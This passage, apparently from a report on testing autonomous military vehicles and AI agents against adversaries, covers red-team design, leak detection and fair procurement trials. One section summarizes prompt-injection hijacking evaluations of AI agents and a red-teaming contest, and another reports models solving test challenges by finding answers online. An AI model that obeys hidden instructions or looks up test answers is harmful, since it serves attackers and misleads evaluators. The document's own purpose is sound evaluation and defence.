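Once the limits are set, the planner has to choose between a fixed script, which is easier to repeat, and an adaptive opponent, which searches harder for weaknesses. The gain from adapting can be large. Suppose the attackers have 20 runs and ten possible attacks. One attack stops the vehicle four times in five and the other nine never work, but the attackers don't know which one works. A script that uses each attack twice will stop the vehicle on an average of 1.6 runs, or 8 per cent. If the attackers instead work through the list in random order and stay with the first attack that succeeds, they will stop it on about 11 runs, or 54 per cent. An enemy who already knew the right attack would stop it on 80 per cent.

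All three figures describe the same vehicle. The scripted figure measures how it does against a mixture of attacks chosen beforehand, and the adaptive figure depends partly on how quickly the attackers learn. Neither is a good estimate of what a well-informed enemy would achieve. To estimate that, the testers should let the attackers search first, then repeat the most damaging attack they have found as a script. In the example, the later runs would give a figure of about 80 per cent. The search runs should not count towards the result, because an attack that looks best after one or two tries may have been lucky.

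SABER's timetable allows for much of this, giving the red team two or three months between experiments to study the results and build new tools. A bidder asked whether the attackers could watch the vehicle and react during a run or between runs. DARPA replied that the attackers would learn from the assessments but would have no back-and-forth with the developers. When another bidder asked about the balance between new attacks and repeatable ones, DARPA called novelty "a heavy focus" and said that repeatability would also be important. That emphasis suits a research programme, but a buyer choosing between two vehicles would probably put repeatability first.

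Automation could eventually make an adaptive opponent cheaper and more consistent. DARPA's slides describe a long-term aim to build a software agent that uses information about a system to recommend attack tools. DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023) describes another DARPA project, which aimed to improve the enemy in army war games. The human operators who play the enemy rely on long-established tactics, so the project set out to build simulated enemy brigades that adapt to the American side's actions.

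An automated opponent could also win a simulated trial by exploiting a fault in the simulator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts how AI looked for imbalances and exploitable rules in war games in DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020. Gamebreaker was meant to find such flaws, but a trial is meant to find weaknesses in the vehicle, so testers should repeat any surprising success on the real vehicle before they count it as a weakness.

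### Too weak, too strong or unlike the enemy

A weak opposing force does most harm when it loses. If it wins, the buyer still learns that even a modest enemy can stop the system. Weak attacks have often succeeded in cyber testing. A presentation published by NDIA (2021), the US defence industry's association, reported that red teams kept breaking into systems that had official security approval, typically using low-level tactics. The approval process had concentrated on scanning for known flaws and applying standard settings.

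When a red team fails, it is much harder to tell whether the system was strong or the attackers were weak. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported on an earlier Pentagon assessment that drew on about 120 cyber tests and events. Some red teams had found the systems harder to penetrate, but the testing office still considered its red teams less capable than the best foreign hackers. The tests therefore could not show whether the defences had improved enough.

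One way to check the attackers is to plant weaknesses for them to find. The control cell could hide five flaws in a practice vehicle, each of which a competent team would have an even chance of finding in the time allowed. If finding one flaw does not affect the chance of finding another, a competent team would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time. If an opposing force found none, its failure to stop the real vehicle would therefore give little reassurance. The flaws need to resemble those the trial is looking for, because a team that is good at breaking into networks may be poor at deceiving a camera.

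SABER's baseline also helps testers check how well equipped the attackers were. If the new tools make the attackers 40 per cent more effective by month 9, a vehicle that did well in month 1 did so partly because its attackers were badly equipped. If the score hardly changes, either the existing tools were already good or the new ones are not, and planted weaknesses would help testers tell which. The vehicle and the terrain must also stay comparable. DARPA's slides describe increasingly difficult terrain, and a vehicle that slows down on it may make the attackers look more effective than they are unless the testers also run it there without any attack.

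An opposing force is too strong when its success depends on something the enemy could not have, such as the full source code or weeks of undisturbed practice on the same course. Developers tend to call any attack that beats them unrealistic, and it is better to test that objection than to argue about it. The test authority can do this by removing one advantage at a time and repeating the attack. If the attack still works without the source code, the objection to that advantage fails. If it stops working, the developer can fairly call the trial unrealistic, but the test authority has learned that the source code needs protecting.

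An opposing force can also have about the right strength and still behave unlike the enemy. Engineers may prefer an ingenious attack on the model where a soldier would use a cruder one. They may also ignore the risk of discovery, since nobody will shoot at them. DARPA plans to vary how easy its attacks are to detect, which matters because a crew that notices an attack may be able to take over and finish the mission. As a practical check, intelligence analysts who had no part in the planning can review the record of the attacks and identify steps the real enemy could not or would not take. The test authority can then report the results with and without the runs that included those steps.

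## Deciding what developers are told and what is withheld

Once the opposing force has a plan, the control cell decides how much to tell developers. The attack plan has to stay secret, but developers who know too little may fail for reasons unrelated to the enemy, such as a radio that doesn't work with the range's network. A sensible rule is to tell developers what they need to build for the mission and the likely enemy, and to withhold what would only help them pass the trial.

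### What belongs on each side

For the vehicle that must carry ammunition ten kilometres within 45 minutes, the control cell might divide the information like this:

| Subject | The developer knows | The control cell withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Load, distance, time limit, type of terrain | Nothing |
| Rules | What ends a run, when the crew may step in | Nothing |
| Scoring | What the testers measure and how they weigh it | Nothing |
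| Interfaces | Data formats, radio links, where recorders attach | Nothing |
| Threat envelope | Kinds of attack allowed, and their limits | Which attacks the opposing force chose |
| Timing | Dates of the trial, length of a run | When an attack starts, and whether a run has one |
| Place | Boundaries of the course | Where on the course an attack happens |
| Order | Number of runs | Which attack comes in which run |

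Developers need the scoring rule because it affects how they should build the vehicle. When the vehicle meets something odd, it should accept some risk if a late arrival counts as a failure, but stop and look again if a collision is penalized more heavily than a delay. Without the rule, developers would have to guess what the buyer wants.

Testers can easily give away whether a run includes an attack at all. A crew that expects one will watch the screens more closely, and a developer could put the vehicle into a slow, cautious mode for that run only. Mixing in runs without attacks prevents this and lets testers measure how much the vehicle's caution slows it down when nobody is interfering.

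The threat envelope is the hardest item to write. Listing three attacks gives the developer most of the plan if the opposing force uses all three, but mentioning only "physical, electronic and cyber means" tells the developer almost nothing. A useful envelope might allow the opposing force to place objects on the course and interfere with satellite navigation up to a stated power, but forbid it to touch the vehicle. It should also state how many attempts the opposing force gets and how much it knows about the system. One check is to show the envelope to an engineer outside the trial. If the engineer can think of many more attacks than the opposing force has time to use, the envelope probably doesn't give away the plan.

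Safety sometimes requires an exception. If an attack could injure the recovery crew, the control cell can warn the developer's safety officer, who then stays away from the engineers until the trial ends.

### A worked example

Suppose the enemy has three possible attacks, and the developer has ten units of effort, perhaps ten months of an engineer's time, to harden the vehicle against them. An attack the developer has ignored stops the vehicle on 80 per cent of runs. Each unit of effort against an attack lowers that figure by eight percentage points. If hᵢ is the effort against attack i, the chance of failure under that attack is 0.8 − 0.08hᵢ, and the three efforts add up to 10.

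A developer who knows that the trial will use only attack 1 spends all ten units on it. The chance of failure falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the vehicle passes every run. A real enemy then picks attack 2, and the vehicle succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

A developer who knows only the envelope spends 3⅓ units on each attack. The chance of failure is 0.8 − 0.08 × 3⅓, or about 0.53, so the vehicle succeeds about 47 per cent of the time whichever attack the enemy picks. This vehicle looks much worse in the trial but is more than twice as likely to get through against an enemy who looks for weak points. The trial result the buyer sees is also about right, whereas in the first case it is 80 points too high.

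The example assumes that:

- the developer cannot get more effort;
- every unit of effort is worth the same;
- work on one attack gives no protection against the others;
- the developer who knows only the envelope divides the effort evenly;
- the enemy finds and uses the weakest point.

The last assumption matters most. Averaged over the three attacks, the specialised vehicle succeeds (100 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 47 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the evenly hardened one. Withholding the plan therefore gains nothing against an enemy who chooses at random. If the enemy uses attack 1 more than a third of the time, the specialised vehicle is better. An army with good intelligence that its enemy relies on one kind of jamming should tell the developer.

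The result also fails if a defence has no effect until it has received all ten units of effort. A developer who spreads the effort then gets 20 per cent against every attack, and would have done better to protect the vehicle fully against one. The opposite case is probably more common, because engineers tend to fix the easy faults first. Early units then achieve more than later ones, which strengthens the argument for spreading.

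If half the benefit of each unit carries over to the other attacks, the specialised vehicle succeeds 60 per cent of the time against an attack it was not prepared for, and the evenly hardened one succeeds 73 per cent of the time. The gap shrinks from 27 points to 13, and it disappears if all the benefit carries over.

Secrecy does not by itself make a developer spread effort across the possible attacks. A developer who knows only the envelope could guess one attack and put all ten units into defending against it. If the trial then uses one attack chosen at random, that developer's average score is also 47 per cent. Guessing does worse only when the opposing force looks for the weakest point, because the score then falls to 20 per cent. A withheld plan therefore works best with an adaptive opponent.

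The same arithmetic shows why the control cell should disclose the envelope. A developer who doesn't know that the enemy is limited to three attacks might prepare for ten. If the developer put one unit of effort into each, the vehicle would succeed only 28 per cent of the time, because most of the effort would go into attacks the enemy cannot carry out.

### Known and new attacks on AI agents

Experiments can measure how much protection against known attacks carries over to new ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), describes one such experiment. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something a software agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do the attacker's work.

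The testers used AgentDojo, a public test framework from the university ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task for a user and comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to attack in AgentDojo's own tests.

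The strongest known attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The attackers developed their methods on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside, so that they, too, could not tune their work to the test. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had written them for those settings.

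A buyer who relied on the known attacks would have thought the agent far safer than it was. But the 70-point gap measures more than the value of secrecy, because the new attacks were tailored to the model as well as unfamiliar. To separate the two effects, the testers would also have needed unpublished attacks written for another model. The gap also does not show that Anthropic had tuned the model to AgentDojo. The model is now more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the method is still good.

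The testers also repeated each attack 25 times on five attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent when at least one success in 25 was enough. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one success would have been almost certain, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. An average can obscure this difference. A developer who is told only that "attackers may try to hijack the agent" cannot tell whether to prepare for one attempt or 25.

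About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, the differences in how often models failed are more informative than the fact that they all did. Some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

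Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A leak of the attack that beat the best system in a trial could therefore do the most damage, as it would probably have worked on the other systems too. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. If so, a developer who repairs that weakness may also protect the system against attacks nobody has written yet, which is the carry-over in the worked example.

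### Missile-defence tests with familiar targets

In early American missile-defence tests, the developer knew nearly everything about the test in advance. Between October 1999 and July 2001 the United States tried four times to destroy a mock warhead in space by hitting it with a vehicle launched from the ground, and succeeded twice. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001) point out in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program*, a working paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the four tests were nearly identical. Each time, the target and the interceptor followed the same paths to the same meeting point at the same time of day.

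The target missile released the warhead and one balloon as a decoy. The two looked very different to the defence's sensors, and the defence had advance information about how each would look. The warhead also carried a satellite-navigation receiver or a radio beacon that reported its position. The testers used this signal to aim the interceptor, so it flew almost straight at the warhead and had to manoeuvre very little.

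The balloon may even have helped the interceptor in the first test. A faulty instrument left the interceptor pointing the wrong way, so it could not find the warhead. It homed in on the bright balloon until the warhead came into view beside it. But the Pentagon's testing office thought the interceptor would probably have found the warhead without the balloon.

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) explains why advance knowledge of targets mattered so much to one developer, the contractor TRW. TRW's software compared the infrared signals from each object with those engineers expected from a warhead or decoy. Reviewers from federally funded laboratories found the software well designed but "fragile". They warned that it could perform much worse if the expected signals did not match the real ones, and they predicted success in the first intercept test only if the targets deployed as expected. TRW's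 software never guided an intercept, because the programme chose Raytheon's interceptor instead. But any system that recognises targets by comparing them with a stored description is somewhat exposed to the same problem.

The number of decoys fell as well. The programme had planned to release nine objects in each of the first intercepts, as it had in two earlier flights that tested only the sensors. It cut the number to two after an expert panel advised that hitting a warhead was hard enough without decoys. Raytheon had argued for keeping all nine. It thought a familiar set of targets would be less risky than a simpler one, because it would not have to revise its software.

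The panel had a good case. The two failures came from a blocked cooling line and from an interceptor that did not separate from its rocket, so the engineers would have learned nothing from an unfamiliar decoy in either test. Gronlund and colleagues also accept that such limits may suit a programme at an early stage.

Politicians mistook the early tests for proof that the system was ready. After the July 2001 success, Senator Trent Lott said, "They hit a bullet with a bullet, and it does work." The test showed that the interceptor could hit a warhead, but it offered almost no evidence that the interceptor could distinguish the warhead from unfamiliar decoys, which an enemy would presumably send. The working paper called for more realistic decoys and for tests in which the defence lacked full advance knowledge. A programme can reasonably tell developers everything in its first tests, as long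 as it says so when it reports a success and withholds more as the system matures.

### DICE's schedule

DARPA's DICE programme, which will test large groups of cooperating AI agents, has an unusually clear timetable for releasing and withholding information. Competing teams will write software that attaches to each agent, coordinates it with the others and keeps it to its assigned role. A separate test team will supply the agents, the simulator and the missions. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 1 February 2027, which would mean the last contest takes place in December 2029.

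| Month | What the competing teams receive | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | Simulator with a military use case | Teams test themselves in month 4 |
| 6 | A centrally controlled group of agents to beat | Contest against that group in month 8 |
| 12, 15 and 18 | New simulator versions, with a focus on adaptation and then robustness | Play-offs between teams in months 13, 16 and 19 |
| 23 | No new release | Play-off to decide which teams continue |
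| 28 | Simulator for larger groups | Public leaderboard evaluation in month 30 |
| 32 | Final simulator | Teams play against copies of their own system in month 33 |
| 34 | Nothing; the test team sets the final use cases | Closed contest between teams in month 35 |

By the last contest, the teams will have worked with the simulator for more than two years, so it will be hard to blame an unfamiliar interface if their agents fail. The agents will still face missions that the teams have not seen.

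DICE withholds the use case from developers, as well as the list of events. In answer to a bidder's question, DARPA agreed that a use case is a broad kind of operation and a scenario is one configured instance of it. The bidder's example of a use case was "search and rescue behind enemy lines." A team that knew this use case could tailor its system to rescues, even without knowing where the enemy would be. Withholding the use case means the team has to build a system that works across missions.

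The test team defines the final use cases only about a month before the contest, which also limits leaks because there are no final use cases to leak during the first 33 months. DARPA could reduce the risk further by requiring every team to submit its software before month 34, so that a leak in the last few weeks would be of little use.

The teams' opponents will surprise them less than the missions will, because by month 35 the surviving teams will have played one another several times. DARPA also expects most teams to publish their research and code, and the contracts require all participants to exchange information. This suits a research programme, since the teams can build on each other's ideas, but a team that has read its rival's code and played against it four times is facing a familiar opponent. An army would have to bring in an opponent from outside the programme to test how the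 agents cope with an unfamiliar one.

DICE also does not test whether, or how easily, an attacker could take over an agent and turn it against the group. DARPA instead plans to instruct some agents to behave as though they had failed, come under enemy control or gone rogue, so the test team does not have to develop any methods of attack. The contest will therefore measure how well the group copes with such agents.

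Suppose a group of agents completes 90 per cent of its missions when one agent in twenty works for the enemy. That result is reassuring if attackers can turn only one in twenty, but it is little guide to performance if they can turn eight. DARPA plans a related test that uses misleading information to try to draw an agent away from its role over 1,000 reasoning steps in the second phase and 10,000 in the third. The results would help a buyer judge how easily the agents stray from their roles, but these attacks can only manipulate the information an agent receives.

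Simulating the takeover makes sense because DARPA wants a group to isolate a bad agent regardless of what made it bad, and because instructions are easy to give and repeat in a simulation that may grow to 100,000 agents. But agents told to misbehave may do so only in the way the test team imagined. A real attacker would choose the agents whose loss would do the most harm and might keep them behaving well until the critical moment. The test team can imitate some of this by choosing the agents and the moment carefully and withholding both choices from the developers.

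Because DICE runs only in simulation, even a good result in month 35 would leave the physical attacks that SABER studies untested.

### The case against secrecy

Security engineers may find it odd to withhold the opposing force's plans from developers. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, and they distrust any system that depends on hiding how it works. By the same reasoning, a sound vehicle should survive an attack that its developer knows about. If the vehicle fails only when the attack is a surprise, the trial may be testing preparation rather than quality.

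But the cryptographers' rule concerns what the attacker knows about the system. It does not require the defender to know which attack is coming, and a real enemy would not announce it. Surviving an announced attack is also only weak evidence that the vehicle would survive others, as the specialised vehicle in the worked example showed. Failing one is strong evidence of a weakness, because the developer had every chance to prepare, so it makes sense to include a few announced attacks in a trial. If the vehicle passes those and fails the unannounced ones, its success probably depends on preparation that it won't have in war.

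The objection is much stronger when the possible attacks are few and well understood. If there are only three, the test authority can announce them all, test each one and report the results separately. The specialised vehicle would then score 100, 20 and 20 per cent, showing that it is not robust. Secrecy is needed when the envelope contains far more attacks than the trial has runs. This is usually the case for a vehicle in open country or an agent that reads email, since small changes can produce a new attack.

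A second complaint is that developers learn less. Engineers who know that an attack on the camera is coming can fit extra recorders and study how the camera fails. Without warning, they may miss the data that would explain the failure, which is a serious loss because each trial is expensive. The control cell can recover much of this loss by requiring full recording on every run and telling the developer what happened after the last run, when the plan no longer has to be secret. Developers can also practise beforehand on attacks of the same kinds, as the DICE teams will in their simulator.

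Once the developer has studied an attack disclosed after a trial, later tests can no longer use it to show how the vehicle responds to an unfamiliar attack. A test authority that expects to test the vehicle again may therefore want to keep a few attacks unused. Withholding the details of a successful attack is less reasonable, because the developer then cannot repair the weakness, and soldiers may end up with a vehicle that the testers know how to stop.

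Withholding the plan can also hide flaws in the test. A developer who cannot see the plan cannot object that an attack is impossible or outside the system's operating envelope until it has ruined a run. A reviewer who works for neither side can check the plan beforehand. The opposing force can also deposit a sealed copy before the first run. When the control cell opens it afterwards, the developer can check that nobody changed the plan to produce a particular result. An adaptive opponent would have to deposit each new version, or at least its rules for changing the attacks.

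### How leaks happen and how testers detect them

One of the best-documented leaks occurred in a test of human guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. In June 2003 the guards defended the plant against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation, according to *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General.

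The inspectors found that two guards who were to take part had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others. But the simulations showed events that would let a guard tell, early in an attack, which of the four it was. After the first attack, the order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower ranks. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and should not be relied on.

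Current and former guards said similar things had happened since the mid-1980s. They described learning which building and wall the attackers would choose, what the target was and whether there would be a diversion. Guards then parked trucks to use as cover, trained for that one building or replaced weaker colleagues with better ones. Some had followed the attackers on their tour of the site before an exercise. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied passing on secrets.

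These two employees also offered an innocent explanation. They said that the guards trained for the most vulnerable parts of the site, and the tests concentrated on the same places. Similarly, a developer who hardens a vehicle's camera just before a trial may have seen the plan, or may simply know that the camera is weak.

The contractor that supplied the guards had also helped to plan the tests in detail. The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between planning the tests and taking part in them, and the agency in charge of the plant agreed. But problems recurred after a security breach in July 2012, when federal inspectors came to test the guards (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, 2012). AP's *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reported that questions from a written test had circulated widely among the guards in advance, and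 the inspector general warned that similar leaks at other sites might have gone undetected.

The 2003 case suggests predicting the result before the trial and investigating if the system does much better than predicted. If simulations had given the guards a 10 per cent chance of winning each of the two hard attacks and a 90 per cent chance of winning each of the two easy ones, their chance of winning all four without a leak would be 0.1² × 0.9², or about 0.8 per cent. With a leak that raised their chance to 80 per cent in every attack, they would win all four about 41 per cent of the time. Even if only one test in twenty leaks, four wins would make a leak about 73 per cent likely.

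That is a good reason to investigate but not to convict anyone. The simulation may have been wrong, or the guards may have cheated in some other way. Several people at Y-12 told the inspectors that guards had covered or disabled the sensors that registered simulated gunshots.

Reserve attacks test more directly whether the plan has leaked. The opposing force prepares twice as many attacks as it needs, and one person draws lots to divide them between the written plan and a sealed reserve. In the worked example, if the plan has leaked to the developer, the vehicle will pass all ten runs under the planned attack but only about two in ten under a reserve attack. An honest developer's vehicle would pass about five in ten under either. The attacks are divided by lot because the reserve attacks might otherwise be stronger, which could also explain a lower pass rate.

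The control cell can also give slightly different copies of the plan to different people. If the developer prepares for a false detail that appears in only one copy, the cell knows whose copy to investigate first. If records of the vehicle's behaviour show it slowing down before its sensors could have detected a decoy, it was reacting to something else. Records of software changes may show that the developer added a defence against an obscure attack a week before the trial, although the developer may have an innocent explanation for that too.

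Software agents can find the answers on their own, even if the developer has followed the rules. CAISI examined transcripts from a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one instance involving o3, an older OpenAI model. Scores alone would not have revealed this, so testers who give an agent internet access need to read what it did. They should also check beforehand whether anyone has published the tasks or the attacks.

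Developers can infer some withheld information from the design of the trial. If the opposing force uses each of four attacks once, there are 24 possible orders. After the first run six remain, and before the last run the developer knows which attack is left. Drawing the attack for each run at random from all four prevents this. Some attacks may then never come up, so the control cell may have to add runs.

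If a leak occurs, the trial can often continue with the reserve attacks, provided the developer has not seen those too. The control cell should still record the affected runs and exclude them from the main result. At Y-12, each live test cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so repeating one was expensive but possible. Preparing the reserve in advance would be far cheaper than booking another week on a range with vehicles, drones and a hired opposing force.

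## Treating competing contractors alike

Testers have to find out how well a contractor's vehicle copes with an enemy. When four contractors compete for the same order, the testers also have to find out which vehicle copes best, and any difference in how they treat the contractors can look like a difference in vehicle quality.

Fair treatment means that no contractor knows more than its rivals about the mission, the scoring or the threat envelope. It also means that all contractors get comparable ground, weather, operators and practice time, and that the opposing force puts equal skill and effort into stopping each vehicle.

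Giving contractors equal information mostly takes discipline. The control cell can send each document to every contractor on the same day and publish its answer to every question. Equal test conditions are harder to provide because testers can't control the weather, but they can measure it and repeat a run after a storm.

Opposition is the hardest test condition to keep equal because attackers learn. Someone who spends Monday trying to stop one vehicle is a better attacker on Tuesday and cannot forget what worked. Equal opposition is also harder to define. Suppose one drone takes its commands by radio and another through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Jamming both with the same power treats them identically but affects only the radio-controlled drone. The cable is a real advantage and should count, but an enemy would soon give up jamming that drone and look for a way to exploit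 the cable. To compare robustness, the opposing force should therefore spend the same skill, time and money on each system and target that system's particular weaknesses. Identical attacks are much easier to arrange and check, so many test authorities will probably settle for those.

### When the opponent learns between vehicles

Suppose four contractors enter identical vehicles. The same opposing force faces each vehicle in turn for 20 runs and improves with practice. The first vehicle completes 70 per cent of its missions, the second 60, the third 50 and the fourth 40. The test authority ranks the vehicles in that order and buys the first, although the scores differ only because of the order of testing. Doubling the runs for each vehicle would not remove the error.

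A Latin square can remove it. This is a grid in which every letter appears once in each row and once in each column. Here the letters are the four vehicles, A to D:

| | Tested first | Tested second | Tested third | Tested fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Round 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Round 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Round 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each vehicle now takes each place once, so each scores (70 + 60 + 50 + 40) / 4 = 55 per cent. If A were 15 points better than the others in every place, it would score 70 per cent and they would score 55, which correctly reflects the difference between them.

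In this grid, each vehicle also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. In a simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), by contrast, B follows A in three of the four rounds. If A and B used similar navigation software, the attackers would usually face B with recent, relevant experience.

The 55 per cent figure depends on the attackers starting every round knowing no more than they did at the start of the first. Testers can reset a software opponent between rounds, but human attackers will remember what they have learned. Suppose they learn all they can in round 1, and every vehicle then succeeds 40 per cent of the time in the other three rounds. A scores (70 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 47.5 per cent, B 45, D 42.5 and C 40. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 30 points to 7.5, but the vehicles still rank in the order they were tested in round 1.

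One solution is to let the attackers practise on a vehicle from outside the competition until they stop improving. Another is to bring in a new opposing force for each round. Each force then faces all four vehicles, so differences in skill between the forces average out too, unless one force is especially good against one make of vehicle.

This schedule is expensive. Giving each vehicle 20 runs in every round takes 320 runs instead of 80. Cutting each visit to five runs would keep the total at 80, but the attackers would have less time to find each vehicle's weak points. Either way, the range crew has to set up a vehicle 16 times instead of four. If each set-up takes half a day, the 12 extra ones add six days, and all four contractors have to keep their vehicles and staff at the range until the end. The contractors will also want to repair whatever failed in round 1, but the control cell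 has to forbid software changes until the last round. Otherwise, it will be comparing vehicles that have changed by different amounts.

The average also doesn't show how far performance fell as the attackers learned. A buyer who expects the enemy to study the vehicle for months should look mainly at the scores from the fourth position in the test order, even though each is based on only a quarter of the vehicle's runs.

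### Other remedies

Drawing lots for the order is easy and stops anyone from arranging a good place for a favourite, but one vehicle still gets the advantage of going first. In the case where A is 15 points better than its rivals, it scores 85 or 75 per cent and wins if it draws first or second place. If it draws third or fourth, it scores 65 or 55 and loses to the vehicle that went first, which scored 70. With a single draw, the best vehicle therefore wins only half the time.

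Freezing the attacks prevents the attackers from improving between vehicles, since every vehicle faces the same script. But if the attackers developed that script by practising on vehicle A, it will contain the attacks that work on A, and A will look worse than it is. Testers can reduce this bias by giving the attackers equal time to study each vehicle, pooling the best attacks they find and running the whole pool against all four vehicles. The attackers will still be more skilled by the time they study the last vehicle, but any attack they find there is also used against the others. This is probably the best option for a competition that cannot run a full Latin square.

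Giving each contractor a separate opposing force also solves the problem of the queue and lets the testers run all four trials at once, but the forces may not be equally effective. If one group of attackers stops 30 per cent of runs and another stops 60, identical vehicles score 70 and 40 per cent, a gap as large as the queue produced.

Giving contractors the same hardware helps a buyer compare their software. In DARPA's off-road RACER programme, all the teams received vehicles with the same performance, sensors and computers, so a faster engine could not explain why one team beat another. Programme manager Stuart Young told HSToday, a security news site, that the shared design let DARPA evaluate each team's autonomy software in similar surroundings and compare it with human driving. Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington took part in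 the programme's third experiment, where a fleet of 12 vehicles covered 246 miles of the Mojave Desert in 24.6 hours.

But common hardware also gives every team the same weaknesses. If a particular glare blinds the shared camera, all the teams will fail, and testers will not learn that a different camera would have worked. The approach makes little sense for a buyer of finished drones, who needs to know how the whole product performs.

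Even when all contractors get the same practice time, its length can favour one kind of system. Two hours of training suits a drone that anyone can fly, while four days gives soldiers time to learn a more complicated and perhaps more capable one. The test authority should match the practice time to the training soldiers will get in service, and tell contractors early enough for them to design for it.

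### What procurement law requires

Under US procurement law, an agency must disclose what it will evaluate but can keep the test itself secret. Section 3206 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires a military agency to list in its solicitation the significant factors it expects to consider, including price, and their relative importance. Federal procurement regulations have traditionally let agencies withhold the rating method. A military agency could therefore announce that resistance to interference matters more than speed without revealing which kinds of interference it will use or when.

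A contractor who thinks an agency broke the rules can file a bid protest with GAO. GAO expects agencies to treat competitors evenhandedly and judge them on the announced factors, although an agency may consider an unannounced detail that follows logically from one of those factors. A surprise jamming attack would probably be acceptable if the solicitation had listed resistance to jamming, but much harder to defend if it had mentioned only speed and range.

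The protester must also show that the mistake could have kept it from winning the contract. In 2017 GAO rejected a protest by the pistol maker Glock, which had lost a US Army competition to Sig Sauer. Glock argued that the Army should have completed another phase of reliability testing before choosing a winner. GAO found that the solicitation allowed the Army to choose after the initial tests, and that any errors in evaluating Glock's proposal had not harmed its chances. A test authority that wants to be able to stop early or vary the attacks should therefore reserve that right in writing before the competition starts.

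Contractors would find unequal opposition especially hard to prove, because they do not see what their rivals faced. GAO can partly solve this by letting a protester's outside lawyers read restricted records under a protective order. The lawyers could then compare the attacks on each vehicle without revealing the plan to the company's engineers, but only if the control cell kept a full record of every attack.

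Many autonomous systems fall outside these rules because the Pentagon often buys prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements exempt from most procurement law. GAO generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use such an agreement, so it would not normally hear a complaint that one contractor faced stronger jamming than another. Companies sometimes go to court instead. Two sued in July 2026, alleging that the Navy had unfairly excluded them from a programme for unmanned vessels (Ceder, 2026, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV*). That allegation is not in itself evidence that the Navy tested anyone unequally.

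### The Drone Dominance Gauntlets

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme uses other transactions to spend $1.1 billion on small attack drones. It chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. Two of the four main Gauntlets took place in 2026. Most of the drones have a human pilot, although many can steer themselves for the last part of the flight.

Companies knew roughly what the first Gauntlet would involve before it began on 17 February at Fort Benning, Georgia, with 26 manufacturers. An early notice quoted by the defence technology news site DefenseScoop described a 10-kilometre strike over open country and a one-kilometre strike in a mock town, both with a dummy payload of at least two kilograms.

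Soldiers, marines and special forces flew the ranked missions after two hours of training, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. They then answered questions about each drone, including whether they would take it into battle. Other evaluators scored strike accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target. The ranking combined these results with an assessment of each company's ability to manufacture. Contractors' own pilots flew an optional test with live munitions.

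The first Gauntlet had no opposing force. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reported that the long-range targets stood still and nobody jammed the drones. However, Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that Travis Metz, who led the programme, said the Georgia pines had unintentionally weakened the radio signals. Some of the best drones at Fort Benning avoided this problem by using fibre-optic cables.

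Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's SkyFall, won with one of those cable drones, scoring 99.3 points. The American company Neros came second with 87.5. Eleven companies received orders for a total of about 30,000 drones. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes Pentagon officials warning against reading too much into the ranking. They described it as a snapshot of how the invited companies performed in these missions and admitted that the drones were not always directly comparable. A fixed-wing drone and a small quadcopter, for example, will perform very differently inside a building.

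Metz also acknowledged that weather and differences between operators had affected the results. By his account, about 60 operators flew some 800 sorties over two weeks. An operator who has already flown four unfamiliar drones will probably handle the fifth better, so operator practice can favour the drones flown later, while enemy learning can disadvantage them. Prior experience may also have mattered, since the Marine Corps and Army had already adopted the Neros drone. Rotating operators through the drones in a Latin square would have dealt with the order effect, but the published results do not show how the organisers assigned operators.

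Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* lists the changes organisers made in response to the companies' comments: faster feedback, longer training for operators and separate missions for different kinds of drone. The programme also planned to add a red team. Metz said Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, would run it throughout the second Gauntlet, using heavy jamming and interference with satellite navigation.

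S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official call for entries, described what companies would and would not know:

| Companies knew | The Pentagon withheld |
|---|---|
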